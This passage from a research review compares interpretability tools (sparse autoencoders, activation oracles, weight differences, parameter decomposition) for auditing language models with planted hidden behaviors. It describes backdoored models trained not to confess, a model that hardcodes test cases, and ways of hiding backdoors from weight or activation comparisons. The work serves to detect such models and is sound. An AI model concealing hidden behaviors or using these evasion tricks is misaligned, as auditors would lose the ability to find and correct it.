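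Some of the tools were white-box, meaning that they use the model's internals, while black-box tools use only text. The white-box tools included SAEs and the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an activation from a middle layer to show which tokens it already favors. A plain list of the strongest SAE latents would be full of latents that are active on almost any text, so the researchers ranked each latent c by

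score(c) = (average activation on the selected tokens) × log(1 / d_c)

where d_c is the share of tokens on which the latent is active in general text. At equal activation, a latent that is active on one token in a thousand scores three times as high as one that is active on one in ten.

On ordinary prompts, both tools raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readouts from the original model did not help, except with the encoded instructions, which that model could already partly decode. The useful signal therefore came mostly from the fine-tuning.

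When the auditor asked for the secret directly, a black-box method called prefilling worked better than the white-box tools. The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. This revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90 percent of the time. The white-box tools did worse because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and then its activations may contain nothing about it. This limit applies to every activation-space method, no matter how good its dictionary is.

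In an earlier draft of the study, the white-box tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models without unrelated conversations, which biased the models' activations toward the secret. They trained the final models on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related text.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted the behaviors by training the models on either conversations that demonstrate them or made-up documents that describe them. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on evasive answers or a method called KTO, which also penalizes confessions.

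The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It writes 25,000 tokens while investigating and then makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them is right. Each tool is tested in 896 runs, 16 per model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, raw text completion, or sampling the user's side of the conversation | 34.5–35.0% |
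| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Sampling the user's side, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results, which made far more difference than the basic techniques alone.

White-box tools helped only on the easier models. On models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, chat alone succeeded 40.2 percent of the time, and the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 percent. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat, while the other four tools averaged about 51 percent. On the models trained with KTO, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

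The best result for SAEs came from a model that is skeptical of regulation when someone asks about specific AI laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But this model was among the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools. Several other tools did better on it, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

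An agent can fail to use relevant information that a tool gives it. One audited model cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE surfaced latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. For someone who has to audit a model with today's agents, this is a failure of the SAE tool. It is much weaker evidence about whether the dictionary describes the model correctly.

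### SAE probes and linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a known property in a model's activations. A linear probe reads the activation vector x directly, while an SAE probe reads the latents f(x):

linear probe: score = w·x + b

SAE probe: score = w·f(x) + b, often with only a few latents allowed

In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that SAE-based probes did worse than plain linear probes. This result contributed to its decision to cut back SAE research. An SAE-based probe loses whatever information the SAE fails to reconstruct, but researchers had hoped that using a few meaningful latents would make up for this by helping the probe generalize better.

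Rare behaviors are harder to detect. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites AxBench results in which the SAE's F1 score fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of positive examples fell from half to 1 percent. F1 combines the share of positives that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Much of the drop follows from how F1 is calculated. A detector that catches 70 percent of positives and wrongly flags 30 percent of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data, but about 0.04 when only 1 percent of examples are positive, because false alarms then far outnumber correct ones. An SAE that looks adequate on a balanced benchmark can therefore be useless for monitoring rare behaviors.

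But a linear probe needs labeled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown behavior doesn't have, so the Google DeepMind result doesn't settle whether SAEs are useful for discovery. AuditBench gives little support for that use, and a comparison on the related task of finding unexpected differences between two models gives no more. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved baseline, which has a language model describe the differences, did about as well as an SAE-based method and usually described them at a more abstract level.

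### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add an activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h at each one:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as h. The oracle then answers a question in ordinary language, such as what the secret word is. It was trained on about a million examples, including yes-or-no classification, predicting nearby text, and questions about a model's instructions. None of the activations came from a fine-tuned model, so the oracle has to generalize to find a planted secret.

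On the secret-keeping models, the oracle identified the hidden word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. In AuditBench, it was one of the two strongest white-box tools but did worse than the black-box tools that used a helper model.

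Oracles often guess wrongly, and they answer even when they have little basis for an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests several ways of attaching a confidence estimate to their answers, which auditors need to decide which leads to follow. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations from secret-keeping models can give oracles blind spots for particular concepts instead of making them better at reading those concepts.

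These results support using activations as evidence, but they don't support activation dictionaries, because an oracle doesn't divide the activations into parts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that using one means giving up mechanistic understanding for a simple interface. A funder could count oracles as a success of the activation-space program, but not as an SAE result.

### Reading the difference between two sets of weights

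Many organizations fine-tune a public model, so an auditor can often get the weights from both before and after. For any matrix, the change in its output on an input x is

W_after x − W_before x = ΔW x, where ΔW = W_after − W_before

Zhong and Raghunathan split this difference by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

One method takes the 20 directions u_i with the largest singular values σ_i from the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix of each layer. It then records the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the activations on ordinary prompts. A later prompt triggers an alarm if its activations have a cosine similarity with any direction that falls outside that direction's range.

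If n ordinary prompts come in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum or minimum on a given direction is at most 2/n, so the chance of a false alarm across t directions is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so the bound guarantees a rate below 1 percent only after about 256,000 prompts. The actual rate may be far lower, because directions that move together produce fewer separate alarms.

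Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Their method flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the method's range as 56 to 100 percent. In one case study, principal component analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10. A direction taken from the weight difference also separated them, and finding it required no triggered prompts.

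Auditing a model is harder than monitoring it, because monitoring detects a hidden behavior when someone uses its trigger, and an auditor may never see the trigger. To audit a model in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the ordinary prompts that most activate each direction. In commercial models, this revealed training on subjects such as mathematics and on writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For one model, they confirmed relevant findings in its public training data. But the procedure can reveal only behaviors that the chosen prompts trigger.

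Goel and colleagues avoid needing such prompts by training an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. They trained the adapter on 4,660 fine-tuned models with known secret topics to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.38 for a model that guessed from the answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter named the topic without the trigger, but a version trained to report the trigger, a three-digit code, got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. An adapter trained on secret topics was also almost useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned.

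Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a similar adapter on hundreds of models with much more varied behaviors. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59 percent of the time with the adapter. The paper reports 53 percent with the next-best tool and 44 percent with the best white-box tool. But AuditBench itself reports 58.0 percent for text completion with a helper model, which would cut the adapter's lead to about one percentage point. On a replica of the model from the 2025 audit, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 learned biases but never the objective behind them.

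It is debatable whether such adapters are weight-space methods. Goel and colleagues consider it an open question whether theirs works on weights or on activations. LoRAcles, which *WaXup* (2026) describes, is more clearly a weight-space method, because it splits a weight difference by singular value decomposition and feeds the pieces to a language model trained to describe the behavior.

So far, giving a capable model raw weights has not been enough for it to detect hidden behavior. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to tell a backdoored adapter from a harmless one by reading their weights, without programming tools. It was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, while random guessing would average 16. It never identified the trigger or the behavior.

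Fine-tuning can serve as a test for hidden behavior. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on examples of a suspected behavior but let only a random fraction of the adapter's parameters change. A model that already has the behavior should learn to show it with fewer parameters. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from without using the triggers for their hidden behaviors. The auditor still has to guess roughly what the behavior is, and the researchers did not compare the method with other auditing tools under realistic conditions.

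### Weight differences against activation differences

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared three kinds of evidence on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B: differences in weights, activations and output probabilities. For weights and activations, they extracted directions at each layer and turned each direction into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top of the list.

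A direction in a middle layer may not point toward the tokens it eventually makes more likely. The researchers therefore also multiplied each direction by a Jacobian averaged over ordinary text, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the output. With a refined version of this step, a word for the backdoor was among the weight difference's first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method when the researchers did not try to hide the backdoors. When they did, some methods worked better than others.

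| How the backdoor was hidden | Weight difference | Activation or output difference |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizing any change in behavior on prompts without the trigger | Mostly unaffected | Fails |
| Reordering the hidden units, or training only matrices that read the residual stream | Fails | Unaffected |

Activation and output comparisons rely on the traces that a backdoor leaves on ordinary text, and the penalty removes those traces. Reordering works because an MLP's neurons have no natural order. Suppose two neurons write the directions u₁ and u₂. If someone swaps the neurons along with their input weights, the layer computes the same function. But subtracting the old output matrix from the new one gives u₂ − u₁ in the first column and u₁ − u₂ in the second, which looks like a large change. An auditor could probably undo the swap by matching each neuron to its counterpart in the original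 model. The other trick works because it doesn't change the matrices the method examines, which are those that write to the residual stream.

The study also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls showed that two apparent detections were false. A method that looks for the trigger in the matrices that read the residual stream ranked it just as high in the controls, so it had found what fine-tuning taught the model to recognize rather than what the trigger does.

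The score requires someone to know the right word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues call it a yardstick and not a detector. It also suits backdoors with a distinctive vocabulary. One AuditBench model, by contrast, agrees with users when they are wrong, and that behavior has no obvious word to look for.

### Where parameter decomposition comes in

None of this is evidence for VPD or related methods, because nobody trains the pieces of a weight difference to be removable. A weight difference can reveal a backdoor even if parameter decomposition never works on large models.

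None of the three head-to-head studies of the two programs includes an audit, and the tools in AuditBench did not include any parameter decomposition.

A hidden trigger would be a hard case for VPD too. Suppose fine-tuning adds the rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where v is a direction present only when the trigger is in the prompt. On all other text vᵀx is close to zero, so removing uvᵀ has almost no effect. If VPD's text sample doesn't include the trigger, nothing in training favors isolating uvᵀ in its own subcomponent. The sum must still include uvᵀ, but training could spread it over several unneeded subcomponents or leave it in the remainder Δ. Similarly, if the trigger never appears in an activation dictionary's training data, nothing in training favors learning a latent for it.

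### A test with four arms

A decisive audit would compare four conditions on the same models:

- chat access and no internals
- chat plus an activation dictionary
- chat plus a weight difference
- chat plus a parameter decomposition

The design would need several safeguards.

1. Plant each behavior in more than one way, and train a control for every model on the same prompts with normal answers.
2. Give every arm the same auditing agent, number of tokens and number of guesses. Set an equal budget for building the tools, and let each method's developers tune theirs on separate models.
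3. Present every tool's findings in the same form, such as a ranked list of labeled parts, so that the agent's trouble with long or noisy outputs doesn't favor one method.
4. In half of the cases, keep the trigger out of all the text used to train the dictionary, fit the decomposition or choose examples for labels.
5. Give all four arms the original model, then repeat the audit without it. Otherwise the weight-difference arm might win only because it had information the others lacked.

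In the parameter-decomposition arm, separate decompositions of the original and fine-tuned models would differ even if the models were identical, because VPD's parts vary between random seeds. It might be better to keep the original model's subcomponents fixed and decompose only the change. The planted changes should also be more complex than a single rank-one adapter, which already has the form of a subcomponent.

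A test would need many models, because more runs on the same few would not average out the differences between models. If a tool's true gain varied between models with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average gain over 56 models would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a measured gain below about 8 points could easily be chance. Models that share a behavior are not fully independent, so adding behaviors would help more than adding runs.

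| Pattern of results | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No tool beats chat alone | The tools found nothing, or the agent couldn't use what they found. Having a judge grade the tools' outputs would show which. |
| The dictionary helps only when its data include the trigger | Dictionaries can help with behaviors that appear in the data, but not with unseen triggers. |
| The weight difference wins when the trigger is absent | Comparing weights avoids the need for the right text. This supports weight-difference tools but not VPD. |
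| Parameter decomposition beats the weight difference | Choosing parts by their effect on the output adds something useful. This would be the best evidence for VPD as an auditing tool. |
| Parameter decomposition and the dictionary both fail when the trigger is absent | Starting from the weights doesn't help if the choice of parts still depends on text. |
| A tool gives the same findings for the controls | It detects what the fine-tuning data contained, not the hidden behavior. |

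The runs without the original model would be the most informative for parameter decomposition, because the simplest competing method gets most of its evidence from that model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied singular value decomposition directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, so a better way of dividing the weights could improve detection considerably.

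## Compute cost and scaling to larger models

The models in AuditBench have 70 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the language model in the published VPD decomposition. This gap exists partly because VPD needs far more compute than a transcoder. Researchers also disagree about whether VPD works on larger models. Cao and colleagues found its components barely interpretable in two models with billions of parameters, but they had tuned it very little.

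### What happens in one training step

Training a standard per-layer transcoder requires only two vectors per token from the model, the MLP's input and its output. The loss is local, so training doesn't involve later layers. Researchers can save the vectors once and reuse them for many transcoders, but the files are large. For the four-layer model, the inputs and outputs of all four MLPs on 500 million tokens take up about 6 terabytes at two bytes per entry, compared with about 0.13 gigabytes for the model itself.

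VPD evaluates its parts by their effect on the final predictions, so it requires running the whole model repeatedly. Each step in Bushnaq and colleagues' training run worked as follows.

1. Run the original model on 64 sequences of 512 tokens, and keep its predictions and the activations entering all 24 matrices.
2. Feed those activations to the causal importance network, which gives a value for each of the 38,912 subcomponents at every token.
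3. Run the decomposed model with random masks and compare its predictions with the original ones.
4. Run it with adversarial masks and adjust the masks to do more damage. Do this twice.
5. Run it once more with the adjusted masks, then update the subcomponents, the importance network and the masks.

That makes one run of the original model and four of the decomposed model. Each of the four also needs a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change if the masks or subcomponents changed.

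VPD's design already takes less compute than SPD's. One of SPD's losses masked a single matrix at a time, which would take 24 runs per step on this model. VPD masks a random subset of the matrices in a single run. Its adversary also carries its masks over from one step to the next, so it needs only three updates per step. This takes more memory, since the adversary stores a number for every subcomponent at every position in the batch.

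| What VPD has to hold in memory | Numbers stored | Relative to the weights it decomposes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 24 matrices | 28 million | 1 |
| Read and write vectors of the subcomponents | 121 million | 4 |
| Causal importance network | 539 million | 19 |
| Adversarial masks | 1.3 billion | 45 |

The importance network is a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048. Its layers have about 403 million parameters. Another 57 million take in the activations of the 24 matrices, and 80 million produce the importance values. In total, the network has 19 times as many parameters as the set of weights it analyzes.

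Nobody knows how much smaller the importance network could be. Bushnaq and colleagues usually make it between half and twice as deep as the target model, but say they have not studied this choice much. They expect larger models to need a larger importance network. If the proportions stayed the same, a model with 8 billion non-embedding parameters would need an importance network with about 150 billion parameters.

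### From tokens to total compute

VPD used 13.1 billion training tokens, 26 times as many as each comparison transcoder and a quarter as many as the original model. VPD also uses more compute per token, so the token ratio understates the difference in compute.

Vigouroux and Sharkey give a rule for estimating that work. They count two arithmetic operations for each weight a token passes through and assume that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Applying the rule to VPD's published settings gives the following rough figures.

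| Work per token | Billions of operations |
|---|---|
| Original model, forward | 0.14 |
| Importance network, forward and backward | 3.3 |
| Decomposed model, four runs forward and backward | 3.9 |
| Total | 7.4 |

Training per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for all four layers takes about 0.2 billion operations per token with 4,000 latents per layer and 1.2 billion with 32,000. Over all training tokens, VPD took roughly 900 times as much compute as the smaller PLTs, 150 times as much as the larger ones, and about four times as much as training the original model.

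These ratios make VPD look somewhat worse than it is. VPD also decomposed the attention matrices, which the transcoders did not cover. Researchers can also get descriptions of different sparsity from one VPD run by changing the cutoff for causal importance afterward, whereas the transcoder comparison needed a separate training run for each number of active latents.

Most of VPD's compute goes to its importance network and to testing so many ablations against the final output. Decomposing weights doesn't in itself require this much compute. ASPD decomposes weights with a local loss, while transcoders trained on the model's final predictions, like VPD, have to run the later layers forward and backward.

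The published training details for VPD don't include GPU-hours. The estimate above implies about 10²⁰ operations, which would take one GPU about 70 hours at a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A real run would probably take several times longer, because small matrices rarely use a GPU's full capacity. Even so, the compute required does not prevent other groups from repeating the four-layer experiment.

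The compute needed to decompose a larger model depends mainly on how many tokens the decomposition needs. A model with 8 billion non-embedding parameters is about 280 times as large. With the same proportions and the same 13.1 billion tokens, decomposing it would take about 19,000 hours on that GPU. If the number of tokens also had to grow 280-fold, it would take more than 5 million hours. Larger models probably have more mechanisms, some of them rare, so they should need more text. Bushnaq and colleagues say that deeper models may also need more adversarial steps. A funder could narrow this range by paying for decompositions of three or four small models of different sizes and measuring how many tokens each needs to reach the same robustness.

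### The largest models so far

Parameter decomposition began with models far smaller than these. Bushnaq and colleagues say they demonstrated SPD on models only slightly larger and more complex than APD could handle. The table compares the largest models used with each approach, including some from earlier sections.

| Method | Model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| APD | Toy models | All weights |
| SPD | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | Mechanisms used on two sentences |
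| VPD | Four-layer model (67 million) | All 24 attention and MLP matrices |
| Targeted decomposition (tPD) | 12-layer model (85 million, without embeddings) | Mechanisms used on two prompts |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small | All 72 attention and MLP matrices |
| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix |
| SWD | Qwen3.5-27B | One MLP matrix |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Qwen3-8B-Base | The MLPs of all 36 layers |
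| Per-layer transcoder | Gemma 3 27B | Single MLP layers |
| SAE | GPT-4 | One layer, with 16 million latents |

Model size can be a misleading measure of progress because a method may decompose only a small part of the model. The matrix that Cao and colleagues decomposed in Qwen-3-8B has about 17 million weights, or 0.2 percent of the model. VPD decomposed more weights than that in its four-layer model. ASPD's largest decomposition is of GPT-2 small, where it covered 85 million weights with components that contain about a billion numbers. That run used four GPUs, but its description doesn't include the running time.

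The Qwen experiment is still evidence that ASPD can scale, because ASPD's loss is local. The decomposed matrix sits about halfway through the model, so training requires running only the first half, with no backward pass through it. VPD would have to run the whole model once for the original predictions, then run the second half forward and backward four times. That is about ten times as much computation, not counting the parts that each method trains. ASPD could also decompose different matrices separately, on different machines.

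A local loss doesn't measure whether the decomposed matrices work together. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some of their per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to preserve the model's final predictions while replacing only one MLP each. Each PLT raised the next-token loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when used alone, but using all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats. Errors could accumulate much further over the 36 layers of Qwen-3-8B, so a good decomposition of one matrix is weak evidence that a decomposition of the whole model would be good.

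The same caution applies to activation-space methods, since the GPT-4 dictionary covers one layer. But cross-layer transcoders have covered every MLP in an 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than 100 times the size of the model used for VPD. AuditBench included an SAE among its tools for a 70-billion-parameter model, so auditors can already try activation dictionaries at that size. In February 2026, Goodfire published an article about harvesting activations from a trillion-parameter model. Harvesting provides the data for a dictionary, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained a useful one at that size.

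### Decomposing only part of what a model does

Targeted decomposition needs much less compute than VPD because it is limited to the mechanisms that the model uses on chosen text. In a toy model with 100 mechanisms, Vigouroux and Sharkey recovered three of them with as few as five subcomponents available per matrix. Training took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

Their decomposition of CSS code in the four-layer model used about 7 percent of the compute of the full VPD run. The savings came from several places:

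- 50,000 training steps instead of 400,000, although each step processed a batch of CSS and a batch of ordinary text
- room for 6,584 subcomponents instead of 38,912
- an importance network of about 52 million parameters instead of 539 million

Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the result matched or exceeded the reconstruction accuracy of the full decomposition, with an adversarial divergence of 0.45 and about 90 active subcomponents per token. The published VPD figures are a divergence of 0.83 (after 20 steps of attack) and 205 active subcomponents, but they come from general text, which is less repetitive than CSS. A fair comparison would need the same attack on the same CSS text.

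Decomposing the 12-layer model took even less compute because the target was only two short prompts. Each of the 30,000 training steps used 128 copies of the prompts and 128 passages of ordinary text, each 64 tokens long, for a total of about 260 million tokens, one-fiftieth as many as VPD used. The importance network was also small, with one hidden layer. Limiting the target made it possible to apply a weight-space method to a deeper model before anyone had worked out how to decompose all of it.

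The targeted decomposition saves compute partly by describing the model more coarsely. On the four-layer model, the same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition, but the targeted decomposition found only 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that two subcomponents of the same matrix can merge when they are always active together on the target text. For example, if a mechanism for import statements and one for library names are always active together on the prompts, the target data provides no way to tell them apart. Broader target text would separate more mechanisms but require more compute.

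Targeted runs are a poor way to build a complete decomposition. Each uses 7 percent of the compute of the full run, so covering 14 subjects would take about as much compute as the full run. Many of the subcomponents would overlap, and together they would not necessarily add up to the original weights. The method makes more sense for narrow questions, such as where a model stores one memorized sequence.

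Reusing a decomposition also spreads the compute used to train it across more projects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, the hackathon project that damaged a model's German, used the published four-layer decomposition instead of training a new one. But a new model still needs its own decomposition, just as it needs its own activation dictionaries.

### Does VPD fail on larger models?

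When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, they considered parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about. In September, Cao and colleagues concluded that VPD's decompositions of larger models were uninterpretable and poor for editing. Near-chance intruder scores and imprecise edits show this for the versions Cao and colleagues trained, but the reason is less clear.

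Cao and colleagues blame VPD's reliance on the final output. A component's effect passes through all the later layers before it reaches the loss, and those layers may weaken it or mix it with other effects. If this is the problem, measuring the error directly at the matrix should help. Yan and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since VPD met their quality standard only when they trained it to rebuild the matrix's output.

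But other results suggest that this is not the main reason for the low interpretability scores. The GPT-2 matrix is in the first layer and has 11 layers after it, and the Gemma matrix has 12 after it. But VPD had an intruder score of 0.37 on GPT-2 and only 0.20, the score expected by chance, on Gemma. Adding the local error to VPD's loss raised the scores by only 0.02 to 0.06 across the three models.

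Without the ablation losses, the version with the local error didn't use the final output in training. PD Transcoder doesn't either, because it learns only from the matrix's output. Yet the two matched only on Gemma, and PD Transcoder scored about twice as high on GPT-2 and Qwen. The source of the training signal can't explain those two gaps. They could come from differences in how the methods choose active components, in their learning rates, or in the extra losses that PD Transcoder borrows from SAE research.

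### The dispute over tuning

Poor tuning is the main alternative explanation. VPD's loss penalizes every active subcomponent, and the weight of this importance penalty sets how strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weight one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

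Cao and colleagues used the same penalty weight, 0.00001, for all three models, but the right value depends on how much each component affects the output. Suppose that removing a typical component raises the loss by 0.00005 in one model and by 0.000005 in another. With this penalty, training would keep the component in the first model and drop it in the second, even if it did the same job in both. Their penalty weight was also one-twentieth of the one used in the original VPD work, although a lower value may be reasonable when only one matrix changes.

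They did adjust the balance for one of their own variants, PD Transcoder with an added ablation loss. They weighted that loss at 0.5 on GPT-2, 0.0011 on Gemma and 1.4 on Qwen to keep it in proportion to the local error. VPD may behave differently, but the weights for Gemma and Qwen differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so it is doubtful that a single setting could suit VPD on both.

Cao and colleagues ran two checks that bear on this objection. In one, they adjusted the importance penalty automatically, aiming for an average of 32 active components per token. VPD's intruder score then went from 0.37 to 0.34 on GPT-2 and from 0.22 to 0.20 on Qwen. The precision of its edits stayed the same on Qwen and fell on GPT-2.

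This makes a badly chosen penalty weight a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out poor tuning in general. Very different decompositions can average 32 active components per token. If the same 32 components are active on every token, the average is on target, but their being active gives no information about the text. VPD's frequency penalty is supposed to discourage this, and its relative weight stayed at 0.5 on all three models.

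As another check, they ignored low causal importances. The cutoff of 0.1 barely helped on the larger models. With a cutoff of 0.01, VPD scored 0.41 on GPT-2, 0.22 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen. On Gemma, the overlap between components was 0.46 with either cutoff, about the same as without one, so weak activations did not cause the redundancy.

The version with the local error benefited more from the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.1 raised its intruder scores on both larger models and reduced its overlap on Gemma from 0.14 to 0.04. A local signal may therefore have helped more than the unfiltered scores suggest.

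Neither check covered the other sensitive settings. VPD's inventors recommend more adversarial steps and a lower adversarial learning rate for deeper models, but Cao and colleagues kept the three steps and the learning rate used for the four-layer model. The importance network usually has between half and twice as many layers as the model, which would be 18 to 72 for Qwen's 36 layers, but theirs had five. That range comes from decomposing whole models, though, and a single matrix may need fewer layers.

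The results therefore show that VPD's published settings, used with few changes, don't transfer to these models. Whether tuning would help matters little to someone who needs a tool today. It matters much more to a developer or funder, because poor settings are far easier to fix than a training signal that fades with depth.

VPD's inventors recommend two measurements for judging whether a run worked: the divergence under adversarial masks and the number of active subcomponents. Reporting both for the Gemma and Qwen runs would help distinguish the two explanations. If the divergence is high, training failed, and the run does not test whether the components are interpretable. If it is low but the components are still unreadable, the problem is more serious, because the run would have succeeded by VPD's own standard.

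GPT-2 small would be a good next model for a complete run. Cao and colleagues describe a VPD importance network for the whole model, with the same width and depth as the original, but their main case studies present only ASPD. With the 442,368 components that ASPD used, such a network would have about 1.5 billion parameters, most of them in its output layer.

To tune VPD properly, researchers might try every combination of three values for each of the three most sensitive settings, which takes 27 runs. On the four-layer model, that would take about 120 times the compute used to train the model, although shorter trial runs would reduce it. People who use VPD as a baseline are likely to tune it less because it takes so much compute, so published comparisons may continue to understate what it can do.

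More compute might not solve every problem. In the discussion under Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement, a commenter expected VPD to struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model uses all of them on every token. VPD distinguishes mechanisms largely by when they matter, so it has little information for separating mechanisms that always matter. One could test this with little compute by building toy models with two, four and eight always-active circuits in the same layer and checking how many VPD recovers.

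## From test results to a decision

An experiment tests one version of a method, with particular settings, on a particular model, so judging a whole research program from its result takes further argument. VPD's components were close to unreadable in two larger models, and ordinary SAEs keep splitting features as they grow, but neither result is enough by itself to justify giving up on the program behind the method.

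### When a failure counts against a program

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos describes a research program as a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they will change when a prediction fails. One of his examples is William Prout's proposal of 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, but purer samples gave the same value. About a century later, chemists learned that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, which ordinary chemical purification can't separate. Prout's core idea was close to right, and the mistake was in a belt assumption about what counted as a pure sample.

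Researchers can always protect a program's core by changing the belt of assumptions around it, so Lakatos judges a program by what those changes achieve. He calls it progressive if they lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away known results.

VPD's core is the idea that a network's weights consist of simple mechanisms, that any one input needs only a few of them, and that the rest can be removed for that input. The rank-one form, the importance network, the loss weights and the adversarial search belong to the belt, so they can be changed without giving up the core. Blaming VPD's weak scores on tuning is therefore legitimate, but not yet progressive. Finding a new penalty weight for each model that raises its score would explain only the results the weight was fitted to. The move would be progressive if someone derived a rule for the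 settings, such as how many adversarial steps a model of a given depth needs, and then used it to get readable components on a new model without further tuning.

The program also made predictions that people can now check. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025), Lee Sharkey, who later managed the VPD project, listed problems with activation dictionaries that parameter decomposition should solve "in theory". VPD's results came out ten months later.

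| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Parts will not keep splitting | Supported on one four-layer model, where the number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same |
| The same method will handle computations spread over several attention heads | Partly supported: subcomponents span heads, but it is unclear whether those heads work together |
| Mechanisms that span layers will appear as single components | Largely untested, because VPD's developers rarely used their clustering step |
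| Features with several dimensions will have clear boundaries | Largely untested, for the same reason |
| No mechanism can go missing, because the parts sum to the weights | True only in a weak sense, since a mechanism can stay in the remainder Δ |

This record is progressive but short, and one prediction came true partly for a different reason than the one given. Sharkey expected the sum requirement to prevent splitting, but the remainder meets that requirement automatically, so the ablation requirement probably prevents most of the splitting.

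The SAE repairs have a more mixed record. Early SAEs made latent activations too small, a fault called shrinkage, which later designs reduced. Matryoshka SAEs then addressed feature absorption, a problem related to feature splitting. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate wherever a narrower one applies, so an "animal" latent might not respond to "cat". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the Matryoshka design as a fairly small change that seems to have made substantial progress on absorption.

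By Lakatos's standard, a repair must do more than fix the fault it was designed for, so better SAEs should also be more useful tools. The evidence that they are is weak. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that lower reconstruction loss may not mean better results on the tasks people care about, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs in several of their apparent uses. As a series of repairs, this work looks close to degenerating. But activation dictionaries have also revealed things nobody had specified in advance, including signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about an entity and that it plans ahead. These discoveries count in the program's favor, although it is unclear how much they depended on the repairs.

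Lakatos thought it could be rational to stick with a degenerating program as long as one admitted its poor record, and he set no limit on how long. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit rules nothing out. A funder who uses Lakatos's standard therefore has to set a time limit.

### Using a method and betting on it

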